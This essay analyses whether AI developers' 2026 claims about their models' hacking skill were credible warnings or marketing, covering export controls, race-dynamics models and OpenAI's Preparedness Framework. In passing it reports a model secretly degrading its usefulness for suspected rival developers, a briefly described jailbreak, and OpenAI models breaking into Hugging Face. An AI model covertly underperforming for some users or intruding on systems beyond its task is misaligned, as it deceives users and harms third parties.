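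Lee (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that Anthropic has said safety was its only reason. That may be how it made the decision, but capacity still mattered in June. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks and to restore it when "sufficient capacity" allowed.

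A shortage doesn't necessarily bring R close to zero, because Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to anyone willing to pay and let the price limit demand. At five times the price of Opus, it would have earned more per chip than Opus as long as it needed less than five times the computing. Outsiders don't know how much computing the model needed, so they can't tell how much revenue Anthropic gave up.

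Someone who is unsure about R can still learn a little from the decision. Suppose an observer initially sees a 50% chance that the model is dangerous, and is certain that a truthful developer would withhold a dangerous model. If the observer is also certain that a bluffer would release its model, withholding raises the estimate to 100%. If there is a 50% chance that capacity is so short that a bluffer would withhold too, the estimate rises only to 67%. If that chance is 90%, the estimate rises to about 53%. Given what was public about Anthropic's capacity, the restriction in April was probably weak evidence of danger. Outsiders' tests were much better evidence.

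The filters on Fable 5 are a more convincing signal, because a chip shortage explains them less well. When a user asked about hacking or certain topics in biology and chemistry, Fable 5 passed the request to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected this to happen in less than 5% of sessions, so the filters can't have saved much computing. Anthropic also acknowledged users' complaints that the filters were too broad. It kept customers' data for 30 days to help detect attacks, which probably cost it sales, because companies in regulated industries often need to opt out of such storage. A company that was bluffing about the danger would have had little reason to annoy customers in these ways.

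Some of the restrictions had a commercial purpose, however. iTnews reports that Fable 5 also detected large-scale attempts to copy its abilities into competing models, and that it secretly became less useful to anyone who seemed to be building a rival frontier model. Anthropic used the same release to protect its business and limit misuse, so it is hard to tell why a restriction exists without looking at what it blocks.

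### Repeated warnings and the charge of hypocrisy

People may stop believing a developer that often warns of danger. Amodei was OpenAI's research director in 2019, when the company withheld GPT-2, and Mint recalls that he insisted the world needed time to prepare. OpenAI released the full model that year without disaster. When Amodei warned about Mythos seven years later, Mint thought such claims normally deserved suspicion but that he might be right this time, partly because Google had joined Project Glasswing even though it was a direct competitor.

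The release of Fable 5 renewed the suspicion. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* expressed sympathy for the cynics who called Anthropic's statements scare-mongering for marketing, since the company had described Mythos Preview as too dangerous for the public only two months earlier. Anthropic said its safeguards had improved, and Dianne Na Penn, its head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing the model because it felt more confident in them. This is consistent with the April warning, but someone who had read only the headlines would have thought the company changed its mind as soon as it had a product ready.

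Successful precautions make it harder to tell whether a developer's warning was justified. If a developer withholds a model, improves the safeguards and then releases it without a disaster, the precautions may have worked or the model may never have been dangerous. People who suspected a bluff have no reason to change their minds. GPT-2 leaves the same uncertainty, although others soon built comparable models without any wave of disasters, which makes the original fear look exaggerated.

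So far, mainly commentators have come to doubt developers' warnings. The emergency meeting with the big banks in April suggests that officials with the power to act still took Anthropic seriously. No public poll or market study seems to have measured whether such warnings make customers trust a developer more or less, or buy more from it. To find out, researchers could show two similar groups of buyers the same test results, include the warnings for only one group, and compare what each would pay.

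OpenAI was accused of hypocrisy when it restricted the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber only weeks after Altman's remarks. It has a partial defence, because Altman had objected to frightening people, and OpenAI restricted the preview without doing that, describing it in modest terms. But this defence doesn't cover the August launch post for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which opens with a warning close to the bomb-shelter pitch that Altman had accused Anthropic of making.

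### The June export controls

The most damaging consequence came on 12 June, when the American government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls require a company to get a licence before supplying certain goods or technology to foreigners. This was their first known use against a particular frontier AI model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

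Herrera and Nolan traced the immediate cause to Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. A couple of days after Fable 5's public release, Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it in a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking skill of every developer's frontier models.

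The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models within 90 minutes. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then ordered the company to get approval before any foreign national used either model. The rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

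Anthropic and administration officials disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws in it. Anthropic said the demonstration it saw had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The officials maintained that the technique unlocked dangerous hacking capabilities.

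Officials were also unhappy about who had access to Mythos. The Washington Post reported that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, then learned that about 50 more already had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic quickly revoked its access, according to a person close to the company, but the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency pushed for export controls. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also cites suspicions that a China-linked group had used Mythos, although it was unclear which group or how it had got in. Anthropic had said publicly that only selected organisations could safely have the model, so any doubt about who was using it was far more damaging than for an ordinary product.

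Much of the rest is disputed. One official told the Post that Anthropic hadn't complied with a voluntary testing scheme under a recent executive order, but Trump had signed the order only on 2 June and officials had 60 days to design part of the process. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials accuse Anthropic of dismissing Amazon's findings, while a source close to the company denies that it refused to resolve the problem. Anthropic says it had explicit government approval to release Fable 5. The two sides had also been fighting since early in the year over military use of Anthropic's models, but Sacks said that fight had nothing to do with the order.

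### What part did Anthropic's own claims play?

Anthropic's publicity had probably already made officials more likely to treat a report about a Mythos model as an emergency, though it isn't the immediate cause in any of these accounts. Bessent was already leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because of the threat to the financial system. At the launch on 9 June, Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 had "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world", quoted in NDTV Profit's *What Makes Fable 5, Mythos 5 Prized Assets Of United States* (2026). Axios wrote that the company had been "spooking the Trump administration and the public" with its own model's hacking skill.

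Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes the programmer and blogger Simon Willison making a similar point. Willison said that officials without technical knowledge had heard for months that models able to "craft cyber attacks" were uniquely dangerous, and now seemed ready to ban any model that could help people secure their code. The warnings may also have contributed to the trouble over the access list, since they created much of the demand that Anthropic was trying to meet.

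Anthropic's defence supports this explanation. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, as Anthropic said, then officials were reacting more to the model's reputation than to anything the jailbreak had produced. But that reputation came from AISI's tests as well as Anthropic's claims. The tests had found Mythos Preview unusually good at hacking, so governments would have had some reason to worry even if Anthropic had said nothing.

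OpenAI released the full GPT-5.5-Cyber, a close rival to Mythos 5, ten days after the order. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* describes a launch with much less fanfare and political resistance. OpenAI's quieter publicity may have contributed to the weaker resistance, but its model was also for verified defenders, no investor had reported a jailbreak of it to the Treasury, and OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the administration. The comparison can't separate the effect of publicity from the effects of these other differences.

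The claims also made it harder for Anthropic to defend itself. In April it had said that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. On 12 June it wrote that its safeguards made the risks of Fable 5 comparable to those of models already on the market. Both statements can be true, since the first is about a model without those safeguards, but the distinction is difficult to explain during a crisis. Sacks wrote that Anthropic had always said safety must come first and had now put its consumer product ahead of safety.

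Stamos, who had joked about the cartoons in April, was listed first on an open letter calling on the government to reverse its decision. "There was a speeding ticket, and they gave Fable the death penalty," he told the Post. He could believe without contradiction that Anthropic had overdone its marketing and that the government had overreacted to the jailbreak.

The controls lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Nobody has published a good estimate of the lost sales, and Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days, so there were few earlier sales to use as a baseline.

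Other developers had reason to worry too. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) points out that the valuations of both Anthropic and OpenAI depend on customers around the world adopting their most advanced models. A foreign company that saw the American government cut off one developer's models overnight may hesitate to depend on another's. If Anthropic's claims did help bring about the controls, its publicity also harmed its competitors. But the ban may also have won Anthropic some customers, since few endorsements of a model's power are as strong.

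The episode also changes whether withholding a model is worthwhile. Suppose a developer now thinks a loud warning carries a 10% chance of government action that would cost it $1 billion. The expected cost is $100 million, which cuts the value of the publicity in the earlier example from $200 million to $100 million. If withholding the model costs $150 million, a bluffer who would have withheld it before no longer will, while a truthful developer still will. Such penalties make the remaining warnings more believable, but they also give a truthful developer a reason to withhold its model and say as little as possible about why, which hurts anyone who needed the warning.

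### Can an incident report be advertising?

A cynic could read OpenAI's July disclosure that its models had broken into Hugging Face as the most impressive demonstration of the year, because nobody had picked the target. In an ordinary demonstration, the developer picks one that suits the model.

However, OpenAI had good reasons to disclose the break-in even if it expected no benefit. A break-in at another company is hard to keep secret, and OpenAI would have looked much worse if someone else had revealed it. The timing was also poor for a publicity stunt. OpenAI was admitting that its models had attacked a real company only three weeks after the government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, which it had imposed after a report of a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor.

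The disclosure probably made OpenAI's models look more capable, but a security team that wants its own network tested doesn't want a tool that also enters someone else's. OpenAI seems to have understood this, since in November it reportedly claimed that GPT-6 Cyber was restrained, which would reassure customers worried about a repeat of what happened in July.

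## Do capability claims speed up the race between developers?

When a developer announces a new hacking skill, its rivals may respond by moving faster. They may conclude that the skill is attainable and worth paying for, or learn that they have fallen behind or that a competitor has nearly caught up. The announcement may also lead customers and investors to watch a test score, which rivals then have to beat to win business. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, Grey and Segerie (2025) express the common view that race dynamics push developers to release systems before testing them adequately. They don't measure how much of that pressure comes from announcements.

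Researchers have formally modeled one of these effects, that of knowing who is ahead, but their results differ on whether this knowledge makes a race more dangerous.

### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known model of this race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is assigned a random capability c between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

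A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and every team gets 0 after a disaster. If a rival wins and its AI works, the losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. With e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, with e = 1 and µ = 2. If each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level is half its capability. The leader chooses 0.75 and the follower 0.6, which gives them scores of 0.75 and 0.6. The leader wins, with a 25% chance of disaster.

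Now suppose both capabilities are public. The follower has nothing to lose, so it will drop as many precautions as it needs to win. With no precautions, it would score 1.2. The leader has to match that score to be sure of winning, which leaves it a safety level of only 0.3 and raises the chance of disaster to 70%.

Public knowledge would have helped if the teams had been further apart. If the follower's capability were 0.4, the leader could take full precautions and still score 0.5, which the follower couldn't reach. The chance of disaster would fall from 25% to zero. To see which effect is larger overall, the formulas average over every pair of capabilities that chance might produce:

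| Two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

An AI company knows roughly how good its own models are, so the last two columns show the effect of publicity. In the top row, publicizing capabilities raises the average chance of disaster from 33% to 42%. In the bottom row, it lowers the chance, because the teams are less hostile and differences in skill matter little compared with cutting corners.

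The number of competitors matters more. With five teams instead of two in the top row, the chance of disaster is 60% when nobody knows anything and about 67% in the other two cases. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a recent model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues with a similar result, in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed.

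The model leaves out a lot that matters for hacking tools. It assumes a single race with one prize, but OpenAI and Anthropic release several AI models a year and sell them side by side. It also assumes that whatever the teams learn about each other is true, but a launch post may exaggerate what an AI model can do.

### When a small lead decides little

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, dropped this assumption. Their model has two states racing to build a dangerous technology, and a state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability

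1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)).

The number m measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and almost always if m is 60. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of the earlier model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. In the case they plotted, the switch came when m, the measure of decisiveness, reached 6. When luck matters more, states that learn they are close gain little by cutting corners on safety, and those that learn they are far apart can still compete less hard.

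The market for hacking tools doesn't seem to be winner-take-all. OpenAI's lead of 1.8 percentage points on CyberGym in June 2026 didn't drive Anthropic out of business, and Palo Alto Networks tested models from both companies. So if the companies are competing only for customers, news about who is ahead is unlikely to cause the kind of panic described in the 2013 model.

Developers may believe they are competing for much more than software sales, however. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the view that whoever first builds AI as capable as the best humans at every mental task could dominate everyone else. They doubt this, partly because the losers might not stay dominated. But a company or government that holds this view will think a small lead could decide who dominates, and may react much more strongly to a benchmark score than a company that only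 wants to sell software.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's precautions matter. Hacking is closer to this case, since criminals can misuse the second-best model too. Each side gets less benefit from its own caution, because part of the risk depends on the other side. If both sides contribute equally to safety, enmity is at its maximum, and neither side knows its own or the other's capability, the level of safety they choose can fall by half.

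During the Cold War, the United States responded to both true and false Soviet claims. In the account of Emery-Xu and colleagues, President Eisenhower gave the speed of the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. He then raised its priority, and the United States launched its first satellite in January 1958. That month, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

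So a false claim can speed up a rival too. But the United States knew by 1961 that the claim was false and still went on to produce more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so the bluff can explain only part of the build-up.

### A race in which secrecy is dangerous

The economists Fudenberg and Koh reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026). In their model, two firms can change their speed at any time and react to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no risk while the most advanced AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

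Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Whether the firms race then depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters would occur in a race. If the hazard is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain mutual restraint. Between 0.5 and 1, they may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 1, restraint is still an equilibrium, but constant racing no longer is.

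Fudenberg and Koh then assumed that a firm could not see its rival's progress until the rival deployed its technology. A firm that secretly broke the mutual restraint could now build a lead before its rival noticed, and the longer the delay, the larger the lead. In the middle range, restraint survived only if the delay was short enough.

Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model can respond to what they learn about a rival, so they can check that it is still holding back. Teams in Armstrong's 2013 model choose their precautions only once, so learning that a rival is close only frightens them. The 2026 model is more realistic in this respect because AI companies also watch each other for years.

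It supports disclosure more than advertising, though. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview while most people still couldn't use it, so its rivals learned about it sooner. But Anthropic chose when to announce it, and a firm that was secretly breaking a shared restraint would have good reason to keep quiet. There is also no sign that developers were practising such restraint in April 2026, so the announcement could do little to preserve it.

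The effect also depends on how hostile the rivals are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) finds that a lagging state that is only moderately hostile to the leader doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the same work as showing that a wider gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. News that Anthropic was far ahead might therefore have alarmed people in China without making OpenAI more reckless.

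### People racing for £2

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in a simple technology race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They paired players at random, and each player acted for a company. In every round, both players in a pair chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time.

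Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved a player one and a half. Players earned 1 unit of play money each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

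A setback could wipe out the winner's earnings from the race. The risk of one was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, if the winner had chosen Unsafe in every round, and proportionally lower if they had chosen it in fewer rounds.

The rules strongly rewarded a single Unsafe choice. In a nine-round race in the 60% group against an opponent who always chooses Safe, a player who also always chooses Safe ends up with 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins outright and can expect about 103 units, after allowing for the 6.7% risk of a setback. In the terms of Emery-Xu and colleagues, this race is extremely decisive, because a half-step lead wins the whole prize.

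The experiment didn't support the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose it about 56% of the time from the second round on. The researchers later added a group with a 10% maximum, which chose it 64% of the time. Players' willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either.

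The results about competition came from further analysis after these predictions had failed. The clearest was that players chose Unsafe more often if their opponent had just done so. For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, the estimated rate rises to between 57% and 70%, depending on the statistical model. The lowest estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

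The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by 34% in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and by 27% in another (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, by contrast, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again.

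We can learn little about publicity from the experiment because Fernández Domingos and Han never varied what players knew. After each round, everyone saw both players' choices, earnings, risk and progress, so nobody could hide a lead or invent one. To test the effect of capability claims, the researchers would need another group that couldn't see the opponent's progress, and perhaps a third in which players could send messages that might be false.

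An AI company also differs from the players in obvious ways. It has several rivals, along with customers, regulators and a reputation to protect. It decides through committees and has far more than £2 at stake. In the game, only the player who chose Unsafe risked a setback, while a badly protected hacking model can hurt strangers. This last difference probably makes the game too optimistic, since people tend to be more careful with their own money. If the main finding carries over to companies, a developer may react more to news that a rival has weakened its safeguards than to news that the rival scored higher on a test.

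### Did Mythos Preview change OpenAI's plans?

OpenAI's first response came too soon for Mythos Preview to have prompted all of it. On 9 April, two days after Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a product with advanced cybersecurity skills for a small set of partners. A company can't design, train and test such a product in two days. OpenAI had also set up its Trusted Access programme in February. OpenAI may have heard about Mythos before the public did, because Anthropic had been briefing American officials since early March, but there is no public evidence that it did.

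The press still described what followed as a contest. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Cyber Model to Limited Group in Race With Mythos* (2026) covered the launch of GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April. Çelebi's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access program with GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) presented the next model as following Anthropic's. These articles establish the order of events but not the cause. OpenAI said it was preparing for more capable models of its own over the next few months (quoted in Willison, 2026). Companies seldom admit to copying a competitor, so this explanation does little to establish the cause either.

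Even if OpenAI was already working on the product, it could have brought the launch forward. The announcement of GPT-5.4-Cyber contained no benchmark score, and Willison found it hard to follow. This might be a sign of haste, but it might equally mean that the model was a modest change to an existing one and OpenAI had little to report.

OpenAI may also have widened its access plan to distinguish itself from Anthropic. On 9 April, Axios' source described a small set of partners. By 14 April, OpenAI was promising to make defensive tools more widely available. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this approach with Anthropic's, which gave access to roughly 40 organisations. But only users in OpenAI's highest tier could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, and the source may have been talking about another product.

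There is better evidence that OpenAI's aims changed later. In May, it said the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly meant to refuse less. In June, less than two weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, OpenAI released the full version with a CyberGym score just above its rival's. By August it was training GPT-5.6-Cyber to build exploits, the skill Mythos was best known for. Customers' complaints are a good explanation for the lower refusal rates but a weaker one for the exploit training, although defenders do use exploits to confirm that a flaw is real. Competition with Anthropic is plausibly part of the reason, but outsiders can't be sure without seeing OpenAI's training plans from before April.

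The June launch is also the clearest case of a score becoming a target. A lead of 1.8 points on CyberGym was enough for Axios to cite the result and describe OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as rivalling Mythos. Security vendors were competing on that leaderboard too, with systems that combined several models. Yet Epoch thought CyberGym had almost stopped distinguishing between the best models, so competition for the top position may produce better public relations and better test software without making the models much more dangerous. A harder test such as ExploitGym, where models still had room to improve, would be a more worrying target.

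Anthropic's announcement also led AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc Security to test whether cheaper models could reproduce some of the published findings. These companies were already working in this area, but Anthropic gave them specific examples to test, and they published their results for anyone to read.

### China's answer to Mythos

In June, the Chinese security company 360 presented two tools at a Beijing conference as a homegrown rival to Mythos. Tulongfeng searches for vulnerabilities, and Yitianzhen automates defence. Quartz (2026) quotes the company's founder, Zhou Hongyi, as saying that such a powerful weapon "cannot be held only by others". He has also called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said that China must develop an equivalent, according to OODA Loop's *China’s cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*.

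Zhou was plainly reacting to Anthropic's claims, and his statement that Mythos had sped up the discovery of vulnerabilities a hundredfold went beyond what outside tests support. Wiblin credited the model with about a fourfold increase at Mozilla, which has the best before-and-after figures.

It's much less clear that 360 changed what it was building. Insurance Journal's *China’s 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026) reported in April that the company had been announcing such tools for months. 360 said its "Vulnerability Discovery Agent" had already found close to 1,000 previously unknown flaws, including some in Microsoft Office. Eugenio Benincasa of ETH Zurich, in an analysis summarised by Fixed Intel, dates the claims to the weeks before and after the Mythos Preview launch, so at least some of the work came before it.

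By June, Zhou was claiming 3,432 vulnerabilities, according to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*. That is more than three times the earlier figure, though outsiders can't check either number. The increase could mean that the company sped up after April, kept searching at the same pace, or started counting less serious flaws.

Zhou sells cybersecurity, so he gains when Chinese customers and officials fear an American weapon. His speeches show that a foreign company can use Anthropic's claims to promote its own products, but they aren't good evidence that the Chinese government changed its policy. 360 makes up for weaker models by building a system of agents around them, so its reaction is little evidence of how the companies that train China's most advanced models, such as the developer of Kimi K3, reacted.

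Zhou also put the best Chinese models 20 to 30% behind the best Western ones. If he believed that, the models that assume hostile rivals would predict more risk-taking in response to the gap. But a businessman asking for support has a reason to choose a number like this, because it is large enough to justify urgency and small enough to suggest that China can catch up.

### Would silence have slowed anything?

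The strongest argument that publicity made little difference is that hacking skill comes from general progress in programming. Every large developer wants models that are better at programming because customers pay for them. If Anthropic had never mentioned hacking, its rivals would have trained the same models and found the same skill in them. Grey and Segerie argue more generally that the trends that improve coding can also produce dangerous skills.

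The timing in 2026 supports this. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Training and testing a large model takes months, so most of the work on GPT-5.5 must have come before the announcement. The largest later gain also came from a general model, GPT-6 Astra, which solved AISI's Zero Energy network, which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to solve. Specialized training helped GPT-5.6-Cyber much less, and its results were mixed compared with Sol's.

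However, hacking skill is not only a by-product of better models, because developers also choose whether to build or limit it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to build exploits, while Anthropic tried to limit the same kind of skill in Claude Opus 4.7. TechBullion similarly contrasts Anthropic, which expected the skill to emerge as its models improved, with 360, which assembled a cluster of agents for hacking.

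Both arguments are partly right, because they apply to different things. General progress seems to account for most of what the models can do, so keeping quiet about hacking skill would probably have delayed it very little. Special training has most clearly affected what the models are willing to do. GPT-5.6-Cyber, for example, refused far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Publicity and competition are more likely to have influenced the decision to make a model refuse less, as well as who gets it and how soon. A difference of a few months in timing matters to an organisation that installs security fixes every quarter.

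Keeping quiet about hacking skill might still slow AI progress in general. If claims about it attract customers and investors, developers can buy more computing power and train models that are more capable overall. But nobody has yet measured how much extra money these claims bring in.

### Fear and the calls for a slower pace

Frightening claims could also slow a race by persuading developers that they all face the same danger. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the American government to back an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development.

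In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a greater hazard makes restraint easier to sustain, which somewhat supports the idea that alarming claims helped. But the firms care only about a disaster that would end their own profits. When criminals misuse an AI's hacking skill, other people bear most of the losses, and the developer is affected mainly through lawsuits, lost customers or government action. A claim about hacking may therefore frighten the public much more than it frightens a competitor.

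The timing also makes the April announcement an unlikely main cause. In the five months between the launch of Mythos Preview and Amodei's call, Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and at the start of September OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its Critical rating. A real break-in at another company is more persuasive than a developer's description of what its model might do. The earlier warnings may have prepared people to take the incident seriously, but there is no good way to measure that.

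Warnings from developers also gave opponents of a slowdown an argument. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who said that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. David Sacks made a similar complaint about Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic had never marketed a model on its hacking skill, critics would have found it harder to question its motives when it asked everyone to slow down.

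Keeping quiet would also have had a drawback. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing is likely to promote secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. Voters and legislators can't ask for a slower pace if they don't know how fast the models are improving. But they could learn that from a system card or a government test, without a developer advertising its model as the world's best at hacking.

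A developer's claim to be the best may even weaken the case for slowing down, because a rival country learns from it that someone else has the weapon. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race too, and Zhou's speeches are an example of how people argue for racing in response. Amodei and Zhou both thought that models like Mythos were dangerous, but Amodei concluded that developers should slow down, while Zhou concluded that China needed its own.

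## Can measuring a danger be kept apart from promoting it?

System cards and government tests can show the public how dangerous AI models are becoming, and developers need the same results to choose safeguards. The central proposal in this debate is that developers should keep testing hacking skill for these purposes but stop using the scores to sell models. OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a good test case for this proposal because OpenAI used largely the same tests to justify its strictest safeguards and to advertise the model.

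### How a test result leads to safeguards

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company decides how much protection a model needs. The policy deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For hacking it has two levels:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
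| What OpenAI must do during development | Secure the model against theft, and guard against its acting on its own in large-scale internal use | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |
| What OpenAI must do before release | Put strong safeguards against misuse in place | Reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently, as at High |

OpenAI starts with automated tests, and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a given capability level. Its testers try to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker could, using the most powerful settings, the best available tools and a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, because someone may later find a better method.

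A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached the level, or ask for deeper research, such as attempts by experts. It also judges whether the planned safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

Astra went through these steps in about four weeks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says the company concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and began to monitor everything the model did as an agent. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in as another reason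 for stronger controls.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the most direct evidence for the Critical rating came from laboratory attacks on real software. OpenAI's experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser and gave it the source code, common research tools and up to 64 subagents (helpers that work in parallel). The experts supervised but could not suggest ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that this build of the browser lacked some of its usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. In a similar test, Astra took less than 12 hours to build an exploit that gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system.

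Irregular, an outside tester, got a weaker result. Astra solved many more of its challenges than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still rated Astra Critical, which was a judgement because the card gives no hacking score that would have decided the rating. The definition requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, and the card describes only two such targets in any detail, so a stricter reader could have rated the model High. The documents don't show whether OpenAI chose Critical out of caution or to make its product sound more powerful.

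The policy also let OpenAI decide what counted as compliance. The company paused some training, wrote stricter requirements and restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before it formally rated Astra Critical. This complied with the framework if the new requirements were the "specified" safeguards, but no outsider had to agree that they were. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was rewriting the framework in August but was still using the 2025 definition on 1 September.

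Anthropic used a similar procedure in 2025. It judged that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological skills, while the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 stayed below the threshold and didn't need the stronger safeguards. Anthropic published many results but mostly didn't explain what its thresholds meant or which tests it had based its decision on. In 2026, the safeguards for Fable and Mythos depended on who the user was as well as how capable the model was.

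### Why safety and sales pull in opposite directions

A high rating costs the developer money and restricts its customers. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. OpenAI warned customers that its safety checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company also conceded that the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing vulnerabilities. Delays also cost money, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the new requirements slowed releases and that the company held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

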